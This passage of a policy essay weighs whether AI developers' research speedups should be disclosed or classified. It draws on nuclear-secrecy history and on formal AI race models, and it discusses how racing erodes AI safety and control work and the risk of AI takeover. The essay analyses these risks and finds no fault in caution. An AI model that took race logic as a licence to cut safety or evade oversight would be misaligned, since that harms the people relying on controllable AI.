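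On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, but only to explain a cable he might send later. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi, meanwhile, had written to Joliot that he was working on the same problem, without mentioning secrecy. In March, the French group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists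 and the American groups agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along.

Joliot's group refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the plan seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The French doubted everyone would keep to it, and if they published second they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press release had given them the impression that someone in the United States had already announced their main result. In early April Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish, and Columbia gave up the plan.

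The French published again on 22 April, estimating that each split atom releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks the news may also have helped start the Soviet programme.

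This history weakens the argument that publishing the size of a speedup is harmless because it teaches nobody a method. The March paper reported that fission releases neutrons. The April paper estimated how many, and that estimate prompted scientists to approach their governments, even though it was too high. The parallel is loose, however, because physicists needed the neutron count to judge whether a bomb might be possible at all, whereas governments already know that AI can speed up research.

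### The committee that withheld papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and pressed a government committee to impose secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, because those without a reputation lose most when they don't publish. In late April 1940 an admiral attending the committee told the scientists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

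One result they withheld may have mattered a lot. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and rejected it. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report from an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project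 was far behind for unrelated reasons.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising that their work had anything to do with bombs. Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, had just agreed to hold back a paper describing the whole route, but he hadn't realised what it made possible either. Authors are therefore not always good judges of what is sensitive, which is a reason not to leave decisions about publication to them.

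The Berkeley letter caused protests as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. According to the official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, journal editors who doubted whether they should publish a paper on uranium sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to a small subcommittee of physicists and then told the editor the result. Breit planned to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and credit to their authors, according to Weart. Although the system was entirely voluntary, it controlled all American publication on fission within weeks. In 1946, after some debate among physicists, the *Physical Review* published many of the papers it had held back, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

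A similar system would be harder to build for AI. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, whereas AI developers publish on their own websites and many of their most useful methods never reach a journal. Breit could also preserve his authors' credit for being first, which was what they wanted most. A company that delays an announcement can lose customers and investors, and getting credit later won't bring them back.

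### What the missing papers told Flerov

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had joined the armed forces after the German invasion, kept trying to follow uranium research. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. According to the encyclopedia article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to scientists and officials, including Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. In a passage quoted in Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

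On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved a decree that restarted uranium research. It isn't clear that he ever saw Flerov's letter, though Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, later recalled that the letters had been an essential factor. The Kremlin also had better evidence, since Soviet intelligence had reported on the British and American efforts soon after the invasion (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*). In February 1941, before the invasion, another Soviet scientist, Maslov, had proposed military research on atomic energy in a letter to the defence commissar that cited mostly foreign papers. Published papers, missing papers and spies all pushed the Soviet government towards atomic research, so Flerov's contribution was probably not decisive.

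His reasoning also applies to AI. He could learn something from the missing articles only because such articles had appeared regularly, so a developer that has never published a speedup reveals little by staying silent. Anthropic has published speedup multiples, an index and staff surveys. If it stopped, a foreign analyst could reasonably infer that the figures had become sensitive, and might guess that the speedup was larger than it really was. A government that wants to hide a speedup should therefore act before developers start publishing regularly, and for the leading American companies it is probably too late. The government could ask them to keep publishing harmless figures, but that would mean asking them to mislead the public as well as foreign analysts.

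### The Smyth Report

The US War Department released Smyth's history, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Groves had commissioned it from Smyth, a Princeton physicist. According to a first-hand account of the final deliberations, reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Groves's support for publication had influenced a senior official, but the official still postponed the decision for another day of talks.

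Smyth and Groves had different reasons for publishing the report. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, compares their forewords. Smyth wrote that ordinary citizens couldn't be expected to follow the physics, but that the country's many engineers and scientists could explain the bomb to them. Groves wrote that the book contained everything that could safely be released, and he threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more.

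Groves's representatives wrote the first declassification rules for nuclear weapons to decide what could be published. Groves allowed the outline, such as which ways of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought anyone could piece it together from newspapers.

The government could not easily take back what it had published. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The Princeton University Press edition of September 1945 omitted that sentence. The Russian translation seems to have followed the Princeton text, but it included the missing sentence word for word. An American physicist who compared the versions in 1948 concluded that a Soviet specialist had examined both closely. Wellerstein calls this a common problem with secrecy, because people pay more attention to something when they notice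 an attempt to hide it. METR's public report, which describes what Anthropic removed, gives outsiders much more context than the War Department gave its readers, so a careful competitor also has more to work with.

The Smyth Report is a precedent for publishing what the public needs while withholding what would help a rival. A government could likewise publish the size of AI speedups across the industry and classify the methods. The line is hard to draw, though, since Soviet engineers found even the outline cleared for publication useful.

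### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned the Secretary of War that secrecy would not be a long-term international solution to the bomb. Congress still made secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category called "restricted data" for information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of their special materials, unless the government has declassified it.

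Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government interprets the term to include ideas that private citizens come up with without ever having seen a classified document.

The main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources, interviews and factory tours. The government sued, arguing that public information could become restricted data when combined. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one faster.

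In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately developed ideas as born secret.

Judge Warren worried about acceleration, and Anthropic gave the same reason for cutting its methods from METR's report. If Congress created a similar category for AI research, a developer could break the law by publishing a training method its own staff had invented, or by showing it to an evaluator who lacked clearance. The current Act covers AI research only where it involves nuclear secrets, for example if a model produced a weapon design.

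### Secrecy orders and the dispute over cryptography

The US government can also use patent law to keep inventions secret. During the Manhattan Project, Roosevelt and Churchill approved an effort to file secret patent applications for every invention made in building the bomb, according to *Death of a patent clerk* (Wellerstein, 2013). The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors in peacetime. If a defence agency decides that disclosing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor took no government money. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who break an order risk prison.

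In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, which had long been the business of intelligence agencies. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that its members might break arms-export rules by discussing such work at an international conference. They discussed it there anyway. In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within months. That year Justice Department lawyers also advised that using the export rules to restrict private researchers' publications on cryptography would be unconstitutional.

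The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit. Some did, but the arrangement never gave the NSA control of the field. Researchers' motives largely explain the difference from 1940. Breit's colleagues feared a German bomb, whereas many cryptographers thought that the public needed strong encryption and that the NSA wanted to prevent it.

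Secrecy orders would be a poor way to control AI research. They apply only to inventions that someone tries to patent, and a developer that wants to hide a training method has no reason to apply for a patent. The orders would therefore mainly restrict companies willing to disclose their methods.

### Which powers could reach an AI developer

American law gives officials several ways to control information, but most of them stop short of a private company's own research.

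| Power | What it covers | What it could do about a research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification, under an executive order of 2009 | Information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it | Cover work under a government contract, but not a company's independent research |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and materials | Cover a model's output on weapon design |
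| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Cover methods that a developer tries to patent |
| Export controls | Listed technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States | Restrict the transfer of weights and some unpublished methods |
| Defense Production Act | Industries important to national defence | Require developers to report figures to officials |

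None of these clearly lets officials stop a company from announcing a speedup multiple it measured itself. Officials could get more control through contracts, since a developer that wants government money or computers may accept secrecy as a condition.

The government has used two of these powers on leading developers or their models, but neither use produced a lasting rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and security. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the controls.

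Federal policy in 2025 otherwise favoured spreading American AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July encouraged open-weight models, though it also called for highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and the national laboratories' data and computers. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it did not classify private developers' research. The agencies' warning about distillation in 2026, and the sanctions that followed the Ding case, targeted people accused of taking American technology and left American companies free to publish. When Anthropic cut METR's report that November, it cited its own commercial and safety reasons, not a government order.

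### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for going further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on the coming decade of AI. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years, and he thought the leading developers' security was so poor that they were in effect giving their secrets to China. He predicted that the government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, with companies working under it as defence contractors do, and that the core researchers would move into a secure facility. He thought this was necessary to stop theft and to give the United States a large enough lead that it could use some of it to work on safety.

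In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It proposed giving companies long-term contracts and funding. Some of their work would then probably be classified under the ordinary rules, because the government would be paying for it.

The events of 1939 support part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Voluntary secrecy failed because one laboratory refused and the others did not want to lose credit to it. A law doesn't need everyone's agreement, and a single project would remove the competition for credit among American companies. The carbon measurement also shows that withholding one well-chosen result can keep a rival pursuing the wrong approach for years.

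But a large secret project is hard to hide. Researchers would stop publishing and change employers, and foreign analysts could infer from this that a secret project existed, as Flerov did from much less evidence. Classification would therefore hide the project's methods better than it would hide that the United States was hurrying. The Manhattan Project's secrecy also failed to keep out Soviet spies.

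### When secrecy helps a research team

Supporters of a government project can also argue that secret agencies have a record of invention, including satellites. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) asks whether such agencies succeed because of their secrecy or in spite of it. It presents a mathematical model of a researcher and her manager in a public agency. The secrecy that matters in the model is inside the agency, where the researcher can test an idea without telling her manager.

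Each stage of a controversial project brings political blame. Whoever authorises a stage, the manager or the researcher, takes the full blame, and the other takes only a share. The manager prefers not to authorise an early test that looks wasteful or shocking, because the idea will probably fail and he will take the blame. In an open agency, the project ends there. In a secret agency, the researcher can authorise the test herself and take the blame for it, knowing that if it works, her manager will want the result and will take most of the blame for using it.

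In an example with invented numbers, both people would gain 20 from a finished project. The test costs whoever authorises it 3 and has a one in four chance of showing that the project is worth completing. The manager must authorise completion, which costs the manager 10. At each stage, the other person bears a fifth of the cost.

- If the manager authorises the test, he expects (20 − 10) ÷ 4 = 2.5 from it. That is less than the cost of 3, so he refuses.
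- If the researcher tests in secret, she pays only a fifth of the 10 for completion, so she expects (20 − 2) ÷ 4 = 4.5. That is more than 3, so she goes ahead.
- If the manager doesn't find out about the test, he pays a fifth of its cost and expects 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9.

The two people have the same costs and benefits, yet only one of them will start the work. The manager also does better by not asking, because if he learned the details he would have to shut the project down and would get nothing. He therefore wouldn't monitor the researcher even if monitoring were free and perfect.

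In the model, secrecy helps with ideas that take few resources to test but are so uncertain that a manager dismisses them, and with ideas that look promising but require research that would cause a scandal if it came out. Joseph and Poznansky predict that secret agencies will abandon more of their ideas than open ones, and that the surviving ideas will be more radical.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, is an example of a secret project with uncertain prospects. The Air Force had designed an early version, but its civilian head, Donald Quarles, doubted the technology and would not allow even a mock-up without his approval. The team then planned to cancel the project publicly and continue it under the CIA. MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, is an example of a scandalous project. Its researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. CIA director Allen Dulles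 exempted the project from normal financial controls and avoided learning its details. After about a decade, its chief scientist concluded that the techniques were too unpredictable to use. He later destroyed the files on the verbal order of the CIA's director at the time.

The model gives little reason to classify the work of existing AI developers, because it describes how secrecy gets research past a reluctant manager, and managers at AI companies are already eager for faster research. Joseph and Poznansky also note that firms mainly weigh financial liabilities, whereas the model is about political ones. They cite broad agreement that sharing ideas freely inside an organisation helps innovation, and a government project with strictly separated teams would lose some of that benefit. The model is more useful as a warning about such a project, because a team that could hide its early tests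 from its superiors could also run experiments on automated AI research that they would have stopped.

### What classification would cost

Classification would stop outside evaluators from telling the public most of what they can now. METR could publish its estimate of Anthropic's pace because its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to state its main conclusions and say how much was missing. If the work were classified, METR's staff would need clearances, and officials would decide whether METR could publish even an estimate as rough as "about twice". Congress could still oversee the project through its committees, but MKULTRA shows that an agency can satisfy its overseers without telling them the details. Supporters of classification can reply that METR's readers already have to trust its judgement, so the public would lose less than it seems.

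A classified project would also exclude many of the people who do the research, because most security clearances require American citizenship and the leading developers employ many foreigners. In atomic physics, a rule that kept foreigners out would have excluded the people who first asked for secrecy. According to Smyth, American-born physicists were so unused to military work in 1939 that they hardly realised what needed to be done. The early efforts to restrict publication and get government support came largely from a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard, including Fermi, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner.

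Classification would also cost companies revenue, because they can't sell access to a model without letting customers learn a good deal about it. Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing power than it has in cash, so a government that classified the company's best models would have to replace much of the lost income or accept slower progress. Officials could classify only the research models and let companies sell weaker ones. That would preserve most of the revenue, but the public would underestimate how fast AI was improving, as it does when a company keeps its best models in-house.

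## The view that disclosure speeds up the race

Secrecy about a research speedup leaves voters, officials and safety researchers knowing less. Many people who accept that price do so because they fear a race, in which each side goes faster or takes less care because it thinks another will get there first. Sam McCandlish's claim that Anthropic's methods would be a roadmap for others is one version of the argument. Disclosure could feed a race through three mechanisms:

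- It hands over methods. Rivals who learn what produced a speedup can get the same gain with less work.
- It shows that an approach works. A rival that was unsure whether automated research was worth a large share of its computers can stop hesitating.
- It alarms rivals and governments, who then spend more and take less care, even if they have learned nothing they can use.

The argument is stronger because a developer can always publish a secret later but can't take back what it has published. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make this point in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how several risky fields handle sensitive information. They also worry that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI were careful, the careless 10% might be the most likely to push ahead with a powerful model, and open publication would help them as much as anyone.

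### Published results that others soon followed

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. By August 2021 Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel had announced models of similar size. Wasil and colleagues think GPT-3's release probably sped up the spread of such models by creating publicity, revealing algorithmic insights and encouraging open-source tools. But language models had been growing quickly before GPT-3, so some of these companies would probably still have built large ones, but later.

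The Chinchilla paper, which Google's DeepMind published in 2022, is a clearer case of sharing a method. It showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Anyone with enough computers could apply the rule immediately, and Wasil and colleagues say the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush because it showed rivals how much the public wanted such a product. OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, a model it had described in a paper that March, so rivals already knew the main method. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

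The closest precedent for publishing the size of a gain without its cause is OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI published charts showing that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It kept the training recipe secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores. DeepSeek may have learned from the charts that the approach was worth a large investment. However, in February 2024 it had already published work on using reinforcement learning to teach a model mathematics, and American agencies say it also extracted training material from American models.

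Nobody can observe how long the imitators would have taken without these announcements. Publication probably led to earlier imitation in these cases, but the cases are weaker evidence that it made rivals less careful.

### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Faster imitation can be a good thing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argues that in the short run, publishing code and research mainly spreads existing techniques, which brings economic benefits. He expects these benefits to be small because so much was already public when he wrote. The long-term effect on progress is harder to predict, since companies may invest less in ideas they can't keep to themselves.

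Bostrom is worried about the period just before someone builds superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader in a close race can't pause without giving up its lead. Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still be three months ahead. A developer whose lead has shrunk to three months because it published its methods will finish the work three months behind a rival that skipped it.

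If a rival's research speeds up 2x, it makes twice as much progress during a leader's six-month safety pause. Disclosing the cause of a speedup could therefore hurt a careful leader twice, by shortening its lead and by letting rivals catch up faster during each month it spends on safety. Safety measures that make an AI less effective create the same problem. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could use without falling behind.

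Bostrom thought that early publication might do little harm, because the knowledge would have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could start open and close later, although its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the benefits. This defence of publishing methods weakens as developers come closer to automating their own research.

Bostrom separately considers openness about capabilities, which need not reveal any technical detail. He says it would help societies prepare and help a government see when to take over a leading project. It could also lead to more investment in control where that is most needed. But he adds in a note that, in one simple model, greater transparency about capabilities would worsen the race even if it revealed nothing that helped anyone design an AI.

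### The race model

The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with all values equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
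3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

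The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 4, that rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival. In each of three cases, Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

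If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, every team chooses the same safety level. With n teams, that level is µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is d and the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It holds back only if this is at least as large as the payoff from overtaking, which means s can be no more than d ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses d ÷ e, or 1 if d is larger than e.

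For example, suppose e = 1 and µ = 2, and team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.2. A wins in all three cases, but the danger varies greatly between them.

- If neither knows anything, both choose 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster.
- If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7, so the risk is 30%.
- If both capabilities are public, A's lead is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

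A can't keep its safety at 0.7 once the capabilities are public. B would see that it could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would rather take that gamble than let A succeed. So A has to cut its safety until B has nothing to gain by overtaking.

Public knowledge can also make A safer. If B's capability were only 0.3, A would have a lead of 1.1 and would take every precaution. Without knowing B's capability, A would still choose a safety level of 0.7. The overall danger therefore depends on how often races are close. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to average over all the capabilities teams might have.

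| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, because otherwise the winner is strong and therefore careful. When they are public, two strong teams are also dangerous if they are close in capability.

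Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, which led Armstrong and colleagues to write that danger grows as teams know more. Their formulas don't fully support this, because public information is safer than private information in the third row, where teams are less hostile and skill counts for little. AI developers can hardly return to complete ignorance, since they already measure their own speedups. For them, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much they can gain by taking risks.

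The model also supports the alarm mechanism only indirectly. The leader cuts safety because it knows the runner-up is close. In the model, a leader that publishes a speedup showing it is pulling away should therefore become more careful. The dangerous announcement comes from a developer that is catching up. Capabilities are also fixed, so no team can respond to news by spending more. Related models give mixed results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, for instance, note that public knowledge can keep a team from racing in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

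### Evidence that rivals respond with less care

*Racing to the Precipice* focuses on the pressure on the leader, but an experiment with human players suggests that those who are behind may be the greater danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They didn't know when the race would finish, because each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a leader that announces a large speedup gives everyone else a reason to cut corners on safety. The game is only weak evidence, because companies also have lawyers, customers and safety staff to restrain them.

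*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pressure in the industry, where a breakthrough by one company pushes others to release their own models quickly, often by cutting planned safety tests short. Wasil and colleagues add that the effect can reinforce itself. Careful developers who think the race is close reduce their precautions, which lowers the average standard and puts more pressure on those who remain careful.

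Governments may react in the same way. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This closely resembles the race model's rule that a leader's safety depends on its lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that anxiety about losing to China leads Americans to overreact to selective evidence. Given this anxiety, a Chinese developer that published a 2x speedup would probably frighten American officials, even if its models were still behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

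But Qian's evidence also weakens the case for secrecy. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still believed that China was catching up. A government that is already alarmed without disclosure may not become much more alarmed when it sees a figure.

### Which mechanisms need only the size

The three mechanisms don't all apply to the same information. The table shows what each would need.

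| Mechanism | The fact that AI speeds up research | The size of the speedup | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over methods | No effect | Slight, if dated figures point to a particular model | Strong |
| Showing that an approach works | Slight, because several developers already say so | Moderate, because it shows how much there is to gain | Strong |
| Alarming rivals and governments | Slight | Strong | Slight, once the size is known |

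The case for withholding methods is strong. Chinchilla shows how easily others can use a published training rule, and by Bostrom's argument, that could leave a careful leader unable to pause.

The size of a speedup matters most to a rival that has tried the same thing with less success. A developer that has measured a speedup of only 1.3x may think it has reached a limit. If it learns that Anthropic has reached about 2x, it knows it can do better, and it may move computers and staff from products to automated research. METR's view that no bottleneck was close could encourage the same decision, although the wide uncertainty in METR's estimate reduces the effect.

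A figure can cause alarm even if it is wrong and published without its method, as the reaction to the French neutron estimate of 1939 showed. There is some evidence that a speedup multiple published without its method can have a similar effect in AI. thezvi wrote that METR's report, with most of its evidence redacted, led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. He thought they should have expected it already, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. Changing readers' forecasts is also far from changing how much rivals spend or how careful they are.

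Developers may have little room to speed up in response to a disclosure, because they are already racing. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop all the same, so he had no choice but to join the arms race (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One employee can't speak for an industry, but his reasoning doesn't depend on how much AI is speeding up anyone's research. Governments have more room to respond, since they could still greatly increase their spending or put AI development under military control. The argument that disclosure would alarm rivals into speeding up is therefore stronger for states than for companies, which are already spending as much as they can raise.

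OpenAI has acted as though the risk from publishing such figures is acceptable. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published a record of how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had improved over time. It also called on others to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development. OpenAI may have chosen a measure that reveals little or makes it look good, so its decision doesn't prove that the figures are harmless.

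The alarm argument also depends on what rivals already believe. They have known since METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so they would learn little from a later report of 2.2x, whereas a report of 5x might cause panic. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify for routine updates and easiest for a sudden jump, which is also when officials and the public would most need to know.

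## The view that openness calms the race

Supporters of openness dispute the assumption that hiding the size of a speedup keeps rivals calm. They argue that a developer that can't see how fast its rivals are moving has to guess, and that it will tend to guess high because it could lose the race by underestimating them.

Suppose a developer has a lead worth six months of progress at the old pace and wants to spend three months making its next model safer. In that time, a rival working at 1.3x the old pace would make about four months' progress and still be behind, while a rival at 3x would make nine months' progress and overtake it. A developer that knows its rival is at 1.3x can pause and stay ahead, but one that knows only that the figure is between 1.3x and 3x may skip the pause. If the rival is at 3x, publishing the figure rules the pause out. Openness therefore helps a careful developer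 only when its rival is slower than it feared.

Developers seem to know little about one another's speed, since only Anthropic's published multiples directly measure a speedup. About 1,400 employees of leading developers have signed a letter saying that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Some companies and countries would presumably accept a slower pace if they could see that others had slowed too.

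Rivals find it as hard to see a developer slow down as to see it speed up. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November 2026, he also said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day when training begins. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its share filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and this lends the announcement some credibility. But a rival that can't check the dates has little reason to slow down in return. Amodei made a similar point in September, writing that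 voluntary cooperation between companies would "go better with the verifiability" that resident evaluators provide, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

Secrecy also keeps people outside the companies from asking for a slower race. METR's report changed the minds of some well-informed people. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Neither needed to know Anthropic's methods to react. Still, this argument depends on what people conclude from the news, since an alarmed public could demand a faster race.

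### A race in which luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked out when knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. They keep most of the set-up of the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Capabilities range up to a maximum, µ, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

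Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the state with the higher performance always wins. Other models of such races had assumed that rivals know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where the number e is about 2.718 and m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. As m grows, the better performer becomes certain to win. For example, take two equally matched states and let one cut its safety by 0.2. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 1, to 77% if m is 6 and to 98% if m is 20. Cutting corners is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race.

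Making capabilities public has two opposite effects in the model. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions to win if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on m. In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and high enmity, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. As m falls and luck becomes more important, a state that knows it has a close rival quickly loses its reason to take risks, because cutting corners no longer wins the race. States respond to the same change more slowly when capabilities are private, where the danger comes largely from states that know they are weak and gamble.

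In the model, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, this is the level at which the gain from adding a little more safety equals the loss. The state gains half the amount it adds, because it wins half the time. But its chance of winning falls by m ÷ 4 times that amount, and losing reduces its payoff by its safety level multiplied by the enmity. With complete enmity and m at 5, each state chooses 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The table also applies these equations to unequal states, where a lead of 1 is as much as a state could gain by dropping all its precautions.

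| Decisiveness (m) | Risk if the states know they are equal | Risk if they know that one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
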